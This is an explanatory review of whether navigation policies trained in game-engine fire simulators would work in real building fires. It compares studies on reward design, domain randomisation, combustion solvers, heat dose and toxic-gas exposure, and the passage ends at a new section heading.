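# Whether navigation policies trained in game-engine fires work in real structure fires, and how to check

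## Learned navigation, simulated fire and real structure fires

A navigation policy is a learned rule that turns what an agent senses into its next movement or its next piece of route advice. Researchers have trained such policies to find safe routes through simulated burning buildings, using simulators that often run on video-game engines. Some of these researchers hope the policies will one day guide firefighters through structure fires, meaning fires in buildings as opposed to wildfires or vehicle fires. Whether a policy that does well in a simulated building would also do well in a real one is an open question.

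### Learning a route by trial and error

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. At each step the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image. It then picks an action, such as a step forward or a turn, and receives a numerical reward. One run is called an episode, and it ends when the agent reaches its goal, fails or runs out of time. Early in training the agent moves more or less at random and often walks into fire. Over thousands of episodes, the training software adjusts the policy to make actions that led to a high total reward more likely.

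That total usually gives later rewards less weight. If the rewards are r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, the agent tries to maximise r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is a number a little below 1. The discount gives a short route a higher total than a long one.

Suppose an agent must get from one room of a two-room house to an exit in the other. The route through the doorway between the rooms takes three moves, and a corridor round the back takes six. Suppose also that the rewards match those in the toy wildfire grid from *A Model-Driven Approach for Developing Families of Reinforcement Learning Environments* (2026), which gives +10 for reaching the goal and −1 for stepping on a burning tile, which also ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the doorway route has a return of 10 × 0.9² = 8.1 when the doorway is clear, and the corridor always has a return of 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9. If fire fills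 the doorway in a fraction p of episodes, and the agent cannot tell until it steps in on its second move, the doorway route's average return is 8.1(1 − p) − 0.9p. Training therefore favours the corridor once p passes about 0.24. With a penalty of −10 instead of −1, that threshold falls to about 0.13.

The designer of the simulator chose both the penalty and the value of p. If real doorways burn more often than simulated ones, the policy will keep choosing the doorway. A camera that shows the doorway from the start would help, because the agent could learn to look before choosing. But that policy works only if real fire looks enough like simulated fire on camera.

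In *VULCAN*, Liu and Yan (2026) had teams of simulated robots search burning interiors. The robots' observations combine colour images, depth, thermal images and radar, and their six actions include moving 0.25 metres and turning 30 degrees. An episode succeeds if the team gets within 0.1 metres of its targets, or explores the whole building, while every robot stays within survivable hazard limits. The scanned buildings contain no people, so chairs, sofas, plants, beds, toilets and televisions stand in for them. Liu and Yan tested four existing navigation methods, all designed for ordinary interiors, and adding fire lowered their success rates by only 0.6 to 3.5 percentage points. The success rates alone are not enough to tell whether the methods cope well with fire or the simulated fire is mild.

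### Drawing a fire and computing one

A game engine such as Unreal Engine stores the geometry of a virtual building, moves the objects in it, and renders the view from any chosen point many times a second. If a programmer attaches that point to the agent, the rendered view becomes the agent's camera feed. The engine resets the building after each episode.

Fire in a game engine is typically a visual effect. *Fire as a Service* (Wagner, Rao and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot simulators commonly render flames and smoke as particle systems (swarms of small sprites that rise and fade) or animated textures, with no model of heat transfer. An artist sets the flame's size and duration. The flame uses no oxygen, so it burns just as well in a sealed room, and it doesn't heat the agent unless someone writes a rule for that.

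The National Academies' *A Primer on Fire and Fire Hazard* explains that in a real flame, oxygen reacts with fuel vapour. Heat drives vapour out of a sofa, the vapour mixes with air and burns, and the heat from burning drives out more vapour. Software that computes combustion has to model this loop. It divides the air into small cells and tracks the temperature, gas velocity, fuel and oxygen in each. At every time step, it calculates how much fuel burns, how much heat that releases, and where the hot gas and smoke go. Because heat, smoke and gas are all computed together, shutting a door in the model changes all of them.

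The Fire Dynamics Simulator, an engineering program from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), takes minutes to hours to compute each second of simulated fire, according to Wagner and colleagues. At ten minutes per second, a single five-minute episode would take 50 hours, and a thousand episodes would take nearly six years on one machine. Intermediate methods simplify the chemistry to compute the motion of smoke and flame at interactive speed. Computer-graphics researchers have long used such methods, so the term "game engine" is not enough to tell how much physics a simulated fire includes.

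### What happens in a burning room

A room fire starts small, such as on a sofa, and grows as more of the fuel catches. The best single measure of its size is the heat release rate, which is the fire's power in kilowatts or megawatts. Temperature is a poor substitute because fires of different power can have the same temperature. NIST's *Fire Dynamics* gives the example of a candle, which releases about 80 watts, and notes that ten candles release ten times as much at the same flame temperature.

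Hot gas and smoke rise and form a layer under the ceiling, which deepens towards the floor as the fire produces more. Visibility, the farthest distance at which a person can make out an object through the smoke, drops from the full length of the room to a metre or less. It drops at head height before it drops near the floor, which is one reason firefighters crawl.

The layer and the flames also radiate heat. Radiant heat flux is the thermal radiation arriving on a surface, in kilowatts per square metre. NIST gives reference values of about 1 on a sunny day, 2.5 for a typical firefighter exposure, 3 to 5 for pain to skin within seconds, and 60 to 200 for a surface with flames over it. The total received over time is the thermal dose, in kilojoules per square metre, so a minute at 2.5 kilowatts per square metre gives a dose of 150. Radiant heat can burn without flame contact, so an agent that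 has learned only to keep out of the flames can still be burned.

Carbon monoxide and other gases from a fire incapacitate people who breathe them, and fire scientists express the accumulated exposure as a fractional effective dose (FED). A glossary from the firefighters' union IAFF defines it as the ratio of the dose received to the dose expected to produce a given effect in a person of average susceptibility. If a certain concentration would incapacitate such a person in ten minutes, five minutes of exposure gives an FED of 0.5, and at 1.0 the person is expected to collapse. The FED matters from the beginning for the people firefighters are looking for, but firefighters carry their own air, so for them it matters mostly when the air runs out or the mask comes off.

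A fire with enough air may reach flashover, the rapid change from a fire in part of a room to the whole room burning. Gases hotter than 600 °C radiate heat onto everything below them until the exposed surfaces ignite at nearly the same time, when the heat flux at the floor is about 20 kilowatts per square metre. How soon this happens depends heavily on the furniture. Fire Engineering's *Mastering Ventilation to Decrease Firefighter Injuries and Deaths* reports two side-by-side comparisons in which rooms with modern furnishings flashed over in less than four minutes and rooms with furnishings typical of the 1950s to 1970s took more than 29, so a simulator that models the wrong furnishings could get the time to flashover wrong by a factor of seven.

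In a closed house, the fire uses up the oxygen, its heat release rate falls, and the rooms cool, so the situation seems to improve. When somebody opens a door, air reaches the hot unburnt gases and the fire can grow fast enough to flash over. UL FSRI, an American fire research institute, found that after badly timed ventilation, firefighters had about eight minutes to recover before flashover in a fire with older furnishings, and about two minutes with modern furnishings. Limiting the air coming in through the door slowed the fire's growth.

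A route usually goes through doors, and following advice such as "take the door on the left" may feed the fire by opening one. None of the six actions in Liu and Yan's task opens a door, so an agent could not learn about this effect from that task.

### Robots, assistants and the trouble with real fires

A navigation policy can control a robot or advise a firefighter. In a robot, the policy's choices go to the motors, and a bad choice may mean losing the robot. A firefighter has to hear the advice through a mask, understand it, decide whether to trust it and then act on it, possibly several seconds late. Wagner and colleagues work on robots, as do Liu and Yan, whereas *A deep Q-Learning based Path Planning and Navigation System for Firefighting Environments* (Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón, 2020) is about an assistant for firefighters.

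Evidence about a robot therefore carries over only partly to an assistant. Simulators are also weak at modeling the part that differs, which is how the human behaves. In their survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) note that simulated humans are usually simplified agents with preset movements and basic reactions, and that a policy can come to rely on these wrong assumptions. For example, an assistant trained with a simulated firefighter who always obeys at once has not been trained to handle one who hesitates.

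Nobody trains either kind of system by trial and error in real fires. The method depends on failing often, and Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón call doing that in real fire "very dangerous and practically infeasible". Even with nobody at risk, each episode would need a live burn, a real fire that a crew lights and controls, which would destroy the furniture and some of the room. At two burns every day, 10,000 episodes would take almost 14 years. A simulator can produce a flashover on demand and repeat it.

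### The sim-to-real gap

The sim-to-real gap is the difference between a policy's performance in simulation and its performance in the physical setting being simulated. Aljalbout and colleagues call this the performance gap and write it as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where π is the policy and J is the discounted reward it earns on average. They reserve "reality gap" for the mismatch between the two environments. A policy may transfer well, meaning that it keeps its performance in the physical world, even from a crude simulator if the simulator's errors never affect its choices. High scores in a realistic-looking simulator may result from exploiting a flaw, such as a space between two drawn flames where real air would be several hundred degrees hot.

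Part of the mismatch between simulated and real fires is in sensing. A simulated camera or radar returns different data from the real device, and smoke affects each kind of sensor differently. The simulated fire may also grow at the wrong speed, send smoke to the wrong rooms or be unaffected by an open door, and simulating the sensors perfectly would not correct these errors.

Movement is also less predictable in a real building than in simulation. A simulated step of 0.25 metres is exactly that long, but real wheels slip on wet carpet, motors lag, and a firefighter may be dragging a hose. Aljalbout and colleagues identify communication as another difference, since it is close to perfect in simulation but suffers delays and lost data in practice. These problems could affect an assistant that sends advice into a building by radio.

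The remaining part is the range of buildings and fires in the agent's training. A policy that has seen only houses with open interior doors may not respond sensibly to a closed one, however good the physics. In *Physical AI*, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory (2026) calls this a distribution gap. The team also warns of an objective gap, where success in simulation does not amount to real success. For example, a reward that penalises only contact with flame would not penalise a flame-free route through a room close to flashover.

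These errors compound because each action determines what the agent observes next. A misread image can lead to a wrong turn into a room unlike any in training, where the next choice is worse. *Physical AI* cites a mathematical result for policies that copy an expert. If such a policy errs with a small probability ε at each step in situations the expert would meet, its total loss over T steps can exceed the expert's by an amount proportional to T²ε, so doubling the length of the route can quadruple the excess.

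There are three competing views on the gap between simulated and real fires. Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón hold that training in a game engine is a sound foundation for an assistant that guides firefighters. The second view is that a policy's results in a simulator mean little unless the simulator computes heat, gas and smoke. Much of the argument for this comes from Wagner and colleagues. The third view is that only physical trials can support a claim that a policy is safe. It draws on the position in *Physical AI* that performance on the physical system remains the criterion.

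## The case for training in a game engine

Nobody can train an agent by trial and error in real fires, but a simulator allows it, and each failure there uses only a little computing time. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* (2026), a review of how robots transfer what they learn, ranks simulation as the cheapest source of experience in robotics, and an unlimited one. *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) adds that current simulators can simulate hours of real-world experience in minutes on an ordinary graphics card, and that simulated agents can learn from unsafe moments that would be catastrophic in reality. An agent that learned only from safe demonstrations would rarely see situations in which it is about to be burned.

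Simulation also supplies more variety than live burns, since a crew with one condemned house can burn only the rooms in it. *FireNav* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts four hazard layouts into each of 60 indoor scenes, including homes, restaurants and museums, and draws 64,000 training episodes from 40 of those scenes. *FireGround* (Zu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) provides about 2,000 ready-made configurations of rooms, fires and endangered civilians in Unreal Engine 5.

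A simulator can show the same moment with and without smoke, which is impossible in a real fire. Ding and colleagues render a view twice from the same camera position at the same instant, once with smoke, glare and sensor noise and once without. An existing navigation model steered a simulated robot to its goal in 54.1% of test episodes with clear images and 26.8% with degraded ones. The team's own method, which lets features from an image-restoration network influence the model only when they are likely to help, raised the success rate with degraded images to 41.6%.

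But the size of that drop depends on the designer, who decides how thick the smoke is and how much it hides. The same navigation model would presumably have done better in thinner smoke. Liu and Yan made similar choices when they added varying levels of smoke density, flame intensity and heat-related loss of visibility to their scanned buildings.

### The 2020 experiment

Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón built the founding example of this approach. Their system is old by machine learning standards but simple enough to follow from camera image to final score. They make the approach's central claim, that the training results "can be applied to real life fire events". They also reported finding no earlier reinforcement learning for path planning in fires, although *Deep Q-Learning with Q-Matrix Transfer Learning for Novel Fire Evacuation Environment* (2019) was published the year before.

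Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón's virtual building, drawn in Unreal Engine, has several floors, burning objects and smoke. A program called AirSim passes images from the engine to the learning software and movement commands back. AirSim can supply colour, infrared and depth images, and images with every object labelled. The researchers used greyscale infrared frames, reasoning that infrared cameras can see through heavy smoke (the contents of AirSim's infrared frames are a separate problem).

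An image-recognition network, based on one the two researchers had developed for finding objects in thermal images, turns each 224-by-224-pixel frame into 4,096 numbers. They froze this network and trained only a smaller part on top. The smaller part receives the numbers for four frames at once, because a single frame cannot show which way the agent has just moved or whether a flame is growing. It reduces them to 512 numbers and then to one output for each of five actions: forward, back, left, right and jump. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the goal and loses 10 for touching fire, and either one ends the episode.

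### One step of deep Q-learning

The training method, deep Q-learning, estimates Q(s, a), the discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in situation s and the best available actions afterwards. A table could hold all the estimates if there were few situations, but there are far too many possible camera images, so a neural network produces the estimates instead.

After each move the software computes a target for the estimate it has just used:

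y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

Here r is the reward the agent just received, s′ is the new situation, and "max" takes the highest estimate among the actions a′ available in s′. If the move ended the episode, the target is r. The software then adjusts the network to reduce the squared error, (y − Q(s, a))².

Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón give no value for the discount factor γ, so this example uses 0.9. Suppose the network's estimate for stepping forward in a corridor is 4. The agent steps forward and receives no reward, and the highest estimate at its new position is 6. The target is 0 + 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so the old estimate was 1.4 too low and the squared error is 1.96. The software changes the network slightly to bring the estimate closer to 5.4. If the step had led into fire, the target would have been −10 and the old estimate would have been 14 too high. The raw correction is proportional to the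 error, so it would have been downward and ten times as large. Over many steps, the value of the goal and the penalty for fire begin to affect the estimates at positions further and further away.

The agent moved entirely at random at first. The share of random moves fell to 10% over the first 5,000 frames and stayed there for the rest of training, which lasted up to 100,000 frames. If an episode lasted 100 frames, that would be at most 1,000 episodes, which seems modest compared with the "vast number of scenarios" that the researchers cite as a benefit of simulation.

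The software stores its steps in a memory of 20,000 frames and trains on random batches of 32, so it can learn from the same step more than once. This technique is called experience replay. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so random batches give the network more varied examples. Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón also added human runs to the memory. They asked people to steer the agent to the target without touching fire, and to take a different route each time. Reaching the target is the only source of positive reward, and an agent wandering at random through a multi-storey building may rarely get there. The human runs provide successful examples from the start of training.

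### What the agent achieved

The researchers placed 100 targets on different floors of the building. The trained agent reached its target more than 80% of the time. Several route-search methods, including A* (a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route on a map) and a random walk, succeeded less than 5% of the time. If the agent made one attempt at each target, the margin of error on the 80% is about eight points either way, so luck cannot explain the difference.

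The researchers then raised the share of the floor on fire from 10% towards 80%. A* failed once coverage reached 30%, while the learned agent kept reaching its destination at up to 76%, though fire coverage that high would be quite different in a real building.

In the 2021 conference version of the paper, Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón add that they trained the agent at 40% coverage. That would make the 76% result more impressive, since the agent would be coping with worse fires than any it had trained on. But in both versions they mention that for extreme fires they raised the rewards and added a penalty based on distance to the fire. If they retrained the agent under those conditions, it was no longer the agent from the 40% fires, and the paper does not make clear whether they did. In the conference version they also add that the agent got through "with a narrow escape", and that they began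 training with targets close to the agent and moved them further away as it improved.

The abstract's wording also changed. The 2020 version describes the method as a promising foundation for an assistant "capable of safely guiding" firefighters through live fires. The 2021 version states that capability in a separate sentence, in the present tense, as though the assistant already existed. But both versions leave building the assistant to future work, and neither includes a trial in a physical building, with or without fire.

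Bhattarai's doctoral thesis, *Integrating Deep Learning and Augmented Reality to Enhance Situational Awareness* (2021), repeats the 2020 results and outlines the trials that were still missing. The plan was to take a real infrared camera along a set path, with cardboard panels marked with a sign standing in for fire, and to finish at a fire training ground. The panels would be a reasonable first test of whether the system can steer somebody around an obstacle it recognises. They give off no heat or smoke, so the harder test with both would have to wait for the training ground.

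### Planners that get a second look

The comparison with A* is much less informative than it looks, because the search methods planned a route only once, based on the fire at the start, while the learned agent received new images as it moved. Since fires broke out at random, a fixed route was very likely to run into one. For example, if each step of a 20-step route has a 14% chance of catching fire before the agent gets there, the whole route stays clear only 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, of the time, so even a perfect route-finder would usually fail if it could plan only once.

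Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón themselves attribute the failures to planning only once. They did not try the obvious fix of running A* again whenever a new fire appears, so their experiment cannot separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of replanning. The thesis also asserts that previous work could not change course after choosing a path, but the 2020 paper's own literature review includes a robot from 2006 that avoided moving obstacles.

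*HAZARD Challenge* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a better comparison. Its agents had to rescue objects from a simulated room as fire spread through it. One agent used Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that explores possible sequences of actions and focuses on the promising ones. It saved 75.9% of the objects' total value. An agent trained by reinforcement learning saved 46.1%, barely more than the 43.8% saved by choosing among the same actions at random. Planning beat learning by about 30 points in a changing fire, although rescuing objects is a different problem from finding a way out, heat did not affect the agents in the default setting, and a better training run might have produced a stronger learner.

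The best argument for the learned policy is that a planner depends on information about where things are. The agents in that comparison received images with every object labelled, which no firefighter has. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the labels with a recognition model, the planner's score fell to 59.2% while the learned agent's barely changed, at 45.8%, so the gap shrank from 30 points to 13.

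Zu and colleagues also found that recognition is a weak point. They tested five general-purpose AI models as controllers of firefighting robots. On both tasks where they compared camera images with written records of the objects in view, every model saved less property when it worked from the images. Thick enough smoke could plausibly make a planner's map so unreliable that a policy working directly from images would do better. This is probably the strongest reason to keep training such policies, but the 2020 experiment provides no evidence for it because its planners observed the scene only once.

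### What counted as safe

Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón define safe navigation as avoiding any contact with simulated fire. Under the basic rewards, a route that passes very close to the flames scores the same as an equally long one through a cool room, so the agent's narrow escapes would be expected. The extra penalty for extreme fires partly addresses this, but radiant heat, hot gas and carbon monoxide still don't affect the score. The researchers write that the engine's physics uses computational fluid dynamics, the numerical calculation of how gases and liquids flow. They cite a general textbook for this and report no temperatures, heat fluxes or gas concentrations from the simulated building.

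Discounting makes a late arrival worth less than an early one, but the agent receives no penalty for standing still. Suppose the only way forward burns the agent with probability p and otherwise takes it straight to the goal. Going forward is then worth 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 10 − 20p, on average. When p is above 0.5, this is negative, and the agent does better by waiting forever, which scores zero. A firefighter who waited would use up air while the fire grew.

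This is close to what the agent did. When it found no way through, the penalties made it wait until the path cleared or turn back. The researchers concede that staying put in a real fire "is not realistic", and they leave a time limit to future work.

Most of these faults can be fixed within the game engine. A designer can penalize the agent for each step and for time spent near flames. Liu and Yan partly address this by measuring cumulative hazard exposure, the total risk that all their robots experience, alongside the success rate. A defender of game-engine training could fairly say that the 2020 study was a proof of concept with a crude reward and a poor choice of opponents, and that neither flaw is a reason to abandon the method.

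### Varying the simulation on purpose

Even with better rewards, the policy would have seen only rendered fire. The standard answer is domain randomisation, which trains the policy across many deliberately varied versions of the simulator so that it cannot depend on the details of any one of them. If ξ stands for the simulator's settings and J_ξ(π) is the expected reward of policy π under those settings, training maximises the average of J_ξ(π) over the range of ξ that the designer has chosen.

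In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 centimetres. They reasoned that with enough variation in training, the real world might be just one more variation for the detector. They tested it in clear air, but the idea extends naturally to fire. A designer can vary the colour of the flames, the density of the smoke, the furniture, the camera noise and the speed at which the fire spreads. An agent trained in both thin grey smoke and thick black smoke is less likely to depend on the way one artist depicts smoke. Bhattarai and Martínez-Ramón varied the amount and position of the fire as well as the start and the target, but they report no variation in the building's layout or in the camera.

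The range of training conditions has to include something close to reality. According to the robotics text *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026), randomisation can help when the real system falls within or near the variations in training, but it does not guarantee anything about arbitrary conditions. If the range is too wide, the policy may become cautious everywhere. An assistant trained on everything from a smouldering wastebasket to a fully burning house might not send anyone down a hazy but survivable corridor. The same text warns that implausible combinations of settings can make the policy learn the wrong things. For example, if the software draws smoke and heat independently, the policy will often meet dense smoke without heat, and may learn that smoke is a poor sign of danger.

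For this reason, roboticists usually begin by matching the simulator to the real machine. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this calibration as the step that lets randomised versions of the simulator cover real variability. Calibration may not be enough without a better underlying model. *What Transfers in Robot Learning* cites work on four-legged robots in which randomising the dynamics failed until the researchers improved their model of the motors. A robot's owner can measure its motors on a bench, but calibrating a simulated house fire takes measurements from burning houses. Training in simulation therefore still needs some of the expensive real fires it was meant to avoid, though far fewer than trial and error would.

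A deeper limit is that randomisation can vary only the quantities that the simulator contains. *World Models* (2026), a survey of learned simulators, points out that it changes the parameters inside a fixed physics engine, whose basic assumptions may be wrong. In *FireGround*, for example, each object has a store of fuel that burns away at a constant rate and a fire intensity that grows at a constant rate unless a robot suppresses it. When the intensity passes a threshold, the object ignites combustible things within a certain distance. A designer could randomise all of these numbers to produce thousands of different fires, but none would die down in a sealed room or flare up when somebody opened the door, because the equations don't include oxygen. Zu and colleagues built this model to compare decisions under controlled conditions, and they state that deployment on physical robots remains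 untested.

Averaging over the variations also creates a safety problem. Suppose an assistant is allowed to lead its user into fire on at most one trip in 100, and the designer tests it in ten equally likely versions of the simulator. It never does so in nine versions, but does so on eight trips in 100 in the tenth. The average is 0.8 trips in 100, so the assistant passes. If the real building resembles the tenth version, the true rate is eight times the limit.

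The analysis by As and colleagues shows how far an average can mislead. Let C be the expected total of some safety cost, such as burns, with later costs discounted. Then, under their assumptions,

C_real(π) ≤ C_sim(π) + [γL / (1 − γ)] × D

where C_sim is the average cost across the simulated versions, D is the average distance between what the simulators predict will happen next and what really happens, and L measures how sharply future costs change with the agent's situation. At γ = 0.9 the multiplier on D is 9L, and at γ = 0.99 it is 99L, so small errors in the simulator matter much more when the agent has to look far ahead.

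Nobody can calculate D without data from the real system. As a substitute, the team runs several randomised simulators side by side and adds a penalty wherever their predictions of what happens next differ, which teaches the policy to avoid those situations. On two kinds of real robot, policies trained this way kept within their safety limits without any real-world training. But the substitute works only if the differences between the simulators reflect their distance from reality. If ten fire simulators all leave out oxygen, they will all predict that opening a door is harmless, and the penalty for opening it will be zero.

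Aljalbout and colleagues describe work that partly addresses this limit by using recorded real-world data to choose the ranges, so that the variation makes up for effects the simulator lacks. For fire, a designer might add sudden random jumps in growth to imitate what happens when air gets in. The agent would then learn that fires sometimes surge, but not that it should leave the door shut, because the surges would be unrelated to its actions.

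To teach an agent that opening a door can make a fire grow faster, the designer has to write a rule for it. For example, the rule could triple the growth rate of any fire behind an opened door, and the designer could then randomise the factor of three. Game engines allow this, and it would produce a better-trained agent. However, someone has to know about each effect beforehand and write a rule for it. The same open door also lets smoke into the hallway, cuts visibility on the stairs and changes how hot the next room gets.

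## The case for simulators that compute heat, gas and smoke

A combustion solver is a program that computes how fuel, oxygen, heat and moving air affect one another. It doesn't need separate rules for each effect of an open door, because one set of equations produces all of those effects.

Wagner and colleagues argue that firefighting robots need to be trained and tested in simulators that compute heat, gas and smoke. In their view, a robot in a simulator with purely visual fire "cannot reliably assess thermal exposure, hardware survivability, and perception robustness". If a policy has learned to pass too close to the flames, a test in the same simulator will not show the heat damage. One of their examples is the Unreal Robotics Lab, which uses Unreal Engine's particle effects to block a robot's view with smoke but does not simulate combustion.

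### A fire solver beside a robot simulator

Wagner and colleagues' alternative, Fire as a Service, links a standard robot simulator to a fire solver and runs both at the same time. The simulator moves the robot and renders its camera images. The solver keeps its own copy of the walls and furniture. After each step, it takes the latest camera image, draws in the flames and smoke, leaving out any hidden behind a wall, and sends the image back with a set of heat readings. The round trip averages 112 milliseconds on a workstation with one high-end graphics card. The simulator never waits for the solver, so the robot sometimes acts on slightly old information about the fire.

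The solver is Fire-X, which Wrede, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Fire-X*, built for computer graphics. In each cell it calculates how fast fuel burns:

v = A Tⁿ exp(−E / RT) × (fuel)ᵃ × (oxygen)ᵇ

T is the temperature, R is the gas constant, and A, n, E, a and b are constants for the fuel. The rate also depends on the concentrations of fuel and oxygen. For propane, Wrede and colleagues set b to 1.65, so halving the oxygen concentration at the same temperature cuts the burning rate to 0.5¹·⁶⁵, or about 32%, of its previous value. Burning heats the gas, which rises and mixes with the surrounding air. In one of their demonstrations, a flame in a closed container uses up its oxygen, cools and goes out.

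Wagner and colleagues added a model of radiant heat. The fire emits simulated particles that each carry a fixed amount of energy, and virtual sensors on the robot add up the energy that reaches them. Dividing by the sensor's area gives the radiant heat flux q, so the thermal dose over a journey of T seconds is

D(T) = ∫₀ᵀ q(t) dt

### Three routes past three fires

To show how a route planner can use the heat readings, Wagner and colleagues placed a small, a medium and a large fire in a row across a 20-by-10-metre area. They used A* to plan routes from one side of the row to the other. Each step of a route counts as its length multiplied by 1 + wC/100, where C is a radiation score from 0 to 100 and w sets how heavily the planner weights heat. With w at 5, a metre of ground with a score of 20 counts as two metres of cool ground. They then moved a box the size of Spot, a four-legged robot,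 along each route at one metre per second.

| Weight on heat (w) | Length | Thermal dose | Highest flux on the box | Highest flux on the planner's map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 m | 107.2 kJ/m² | 8.4 kW/m² | 55.8 kW/m² |
| 5 | 16.9 m | 52.0 kJ/m² | 3.7 kW/m² | 16.7 kW/m² |
| 30 | 29.0 m | 49.1 kJ/m² | 2.6 kW/m² | 15 kW/m² |

The first detour adds 5.6 metres and halves the heat dose. The second adds another 12.1 metres but reduces the dose by only 2.9 kilojoules per square metre more, because the robot spends much longer in the weaker heat. A designer who penalised only the highest flux would still prefer the longest route, while a firefighter with little air left would probably want the middle one. A simulator with purely visual fire computes no heat, so it gives no basis for choosing between them.

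The map's peaks are about five to seven times those on the box, probably because the map records heat arriving on the ground, while the box's reading is an average over its whole surface, including the sides facing away from the fire. That average could miss a burn on the side facing the fire, which receives much more heat than the average.

The figures for the shortest route are also inconsistent. The route takes 11.3 seconds at one metre per second, and even at the peak flux of 8.4 throughout, the dose would be only 95, less than the reported 107.2. The mismatch might arise because Wagner and colleagues smooth the sensor readings, which lowers peaks, or because the two programs can run at different rates. The shortest route would still have by far the highest dose.

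### Steering by heat

A* planned those routes from a finished map, without any learning. In a separate experiment, Wagner and colleagues trained a small neural network to steer around a fire, sensing the fire only by its heat. The robot had to walk seven metres in a straight line, with a fire 2.5 metres along the way and half a metre to the left or right of the line. An operator who could see the fire steered the robot through 20 runs, which took less than half an hour. The network then learned to copy the operator's steering angle from six numbers: the readings of four heat sensors at the robot's corners and the remaining distance to the goal in two directions.

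The network turned later than the operator because it had to wait for the heat to rise before it could tell which side the fire was on. Wagner and colleagues count the training as a success, but they give no success rate or thermal dose for the network. According to its caption, the one path they plot comes from feeding the network the sensor readings from an operator's run. If so, the network's steering did not affect what it sensed next, so its mistakes could not compound. The experiment shows that the simulated heat contains enough information to tell whether the fire is on the left or the right, which is much easier than finding a way through a burning house.

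Wagner and colleagues tested the effect of delay with a simpler controller, without learning, in which each heat sensor pushed the robot away from the heat while a constant pull drew it towards the goal. With up to one second of added delay between the two programs, the robot still got around the fire. With two seconds, it turned too late and took substantially more heat. They read this as evidence that their system tolerates delay, which is fair for a robot with a normal round trip of about a tenth of a second. The result is less encouraging for a navigation assistant, because a firefighter may need two seconds to hear and understand an instruction, and would walk two metres in that time at the one metre per second used in the other experiments.

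### What stands behind the heat readings

Wrede and colleagues checked Fire-X against FDS, the NIST engineering program, and against measurements from a 1979 experiment with a gas burner in a compartment 1.5 metres square and 3.9 metres high. The temperatures above the burner agreed closely. The flames released 14 to 57 kilowatts, far less than a fire that fills a room.

The comparison was also about temperature, whereas the thermal doses depend on radiation. Wrede and colleagues list the lack of detailed radiation among Fire-X's limitations. Wagner and colleagues' particle model does include it, but they report neither a comparison of its heat flux with measurements nor a trial with a physical robot.

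Two omissions matter more for navigation. Fire-X tracks fuel, oxygen, nitrogen, carbon dioxide, water vapour and a general residue, but not carbon monoxide, and Wagner and colleagues leave sensors for gas concentration and visibility to future work. The solver also receives the building's geometry only at the start, and nothing the robot does afterwards affects the fire. A robot that opened a door halfway through a run would not feed the fire, even though the equations include oxygen.

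### SafeStep and the dose of toxic gas

Researchers at NIST and elsewhere have built a policy around toxic gas instead of heat. Fang, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Development of a Tenability-based Path Planning Model for Building Fire Evacuations*, describe SafeStep, which learns escape routes for a building's occupants by deep Q-learning, the same method as in the 2020 game-engine study. It measures danger by the fractional effective dose, which in its simplest form is

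FED = Σᵢ ∫ Cᵢ(t) / Dᵢ dt

Here Cᵢ is the concentration of gas i in the air the person breathes, and Dᵢ is the dose of that gas, measured as concentration multiplied by time, expected to incapacitate them. Suppose Dᵢ for carbon monoxide is 35,000 parts per million times minutes. A route that takes two minutes at 7,000 parts per million then gives an FED of 0.4, while one that takes four minutes at 1,750 gives 0.2, so the longer route is safer.

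Fuller versions of the formula include interactions between gases. *Tenability*, a textbook chapter, explains that carbon dioxide makes people breathe faster, so they take in the other gases more quickly. If carbon dioxide doubled the breathing rate on the two-minute route, the FED would be about 0.8.

The simplest reward built on this quantity subtracts whatever the agent has just inhaled:

r = −(FED now − FED one step ago)

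Without discounting, these rewards add up to minus the final FED, so the agent that inhaled the least gets the highest total. Standing still in smoke now lowers the total. Discounting would distort the sum. With γ = 0.9, an exposure ten steps later counts for only 35% as much, although it harms the person equally. Fang and colleagues derive their reward from the FED and aim for routes that are both safe and efficient.

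In one test case, the FED on SafeStep's route was about 62% lower than on the route from Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the shortest path. In the other, SafeStep found a usable route where the Dijkstra-based version failed. The importance of a 62% reduction depends on the starting FED. A cut from 2.6 to 1.0 still leaves the average person at the point of collapse, but a cut from 0.05 to 0.02 hardly matters because the exposure was already low.

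The baseline was also at a disadvantage, like the one-shot A* planner in the 2020 study. NIST's *New AI Model Shows How to Evacuate for Fires*, a news release from June 2026, explains that traditional algorithms use only current conditions and ignore the harm that builds up along a route. But a shortest-path algorithm can minimise any quantity that adds up along a route, including FED. Given the simulated gas concentration at every place and time, it could search directly for the route with the least exposure. Beating that planner would be better evidence of the value of learning. SafeStep's practical advantage is that it would use live sensors in the building, so it would not need to simulate the fire during an emergency.

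The release describes the training data only as coming from "a NIST fire simulation tool". Candidates include FDS and CFAST, which NIST's technical reference describes as a zone model because it divides each room into a few layers and treats each layer as uniform. If the data came from CFAST, an agent could not learn to keep to the cleaner side of a room, because the air in each layer would be the same beside the fire as at the far end.

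SafeStep currently handles only single-storey buildings, and NIST's researchers estimate that such technology could start to appear in five to ten years. SafeStep is meant for people who are breathing the smoke, and its FED covers only toxic gases. A tool for firefighters with an air supply would need a measure closer to Wagner and colleagues' thermal dose. A simulator for guiding a firefighter to a trapped person would need both measures, because the trapped person is breathing the smoke.

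### FireGround's simpler equations

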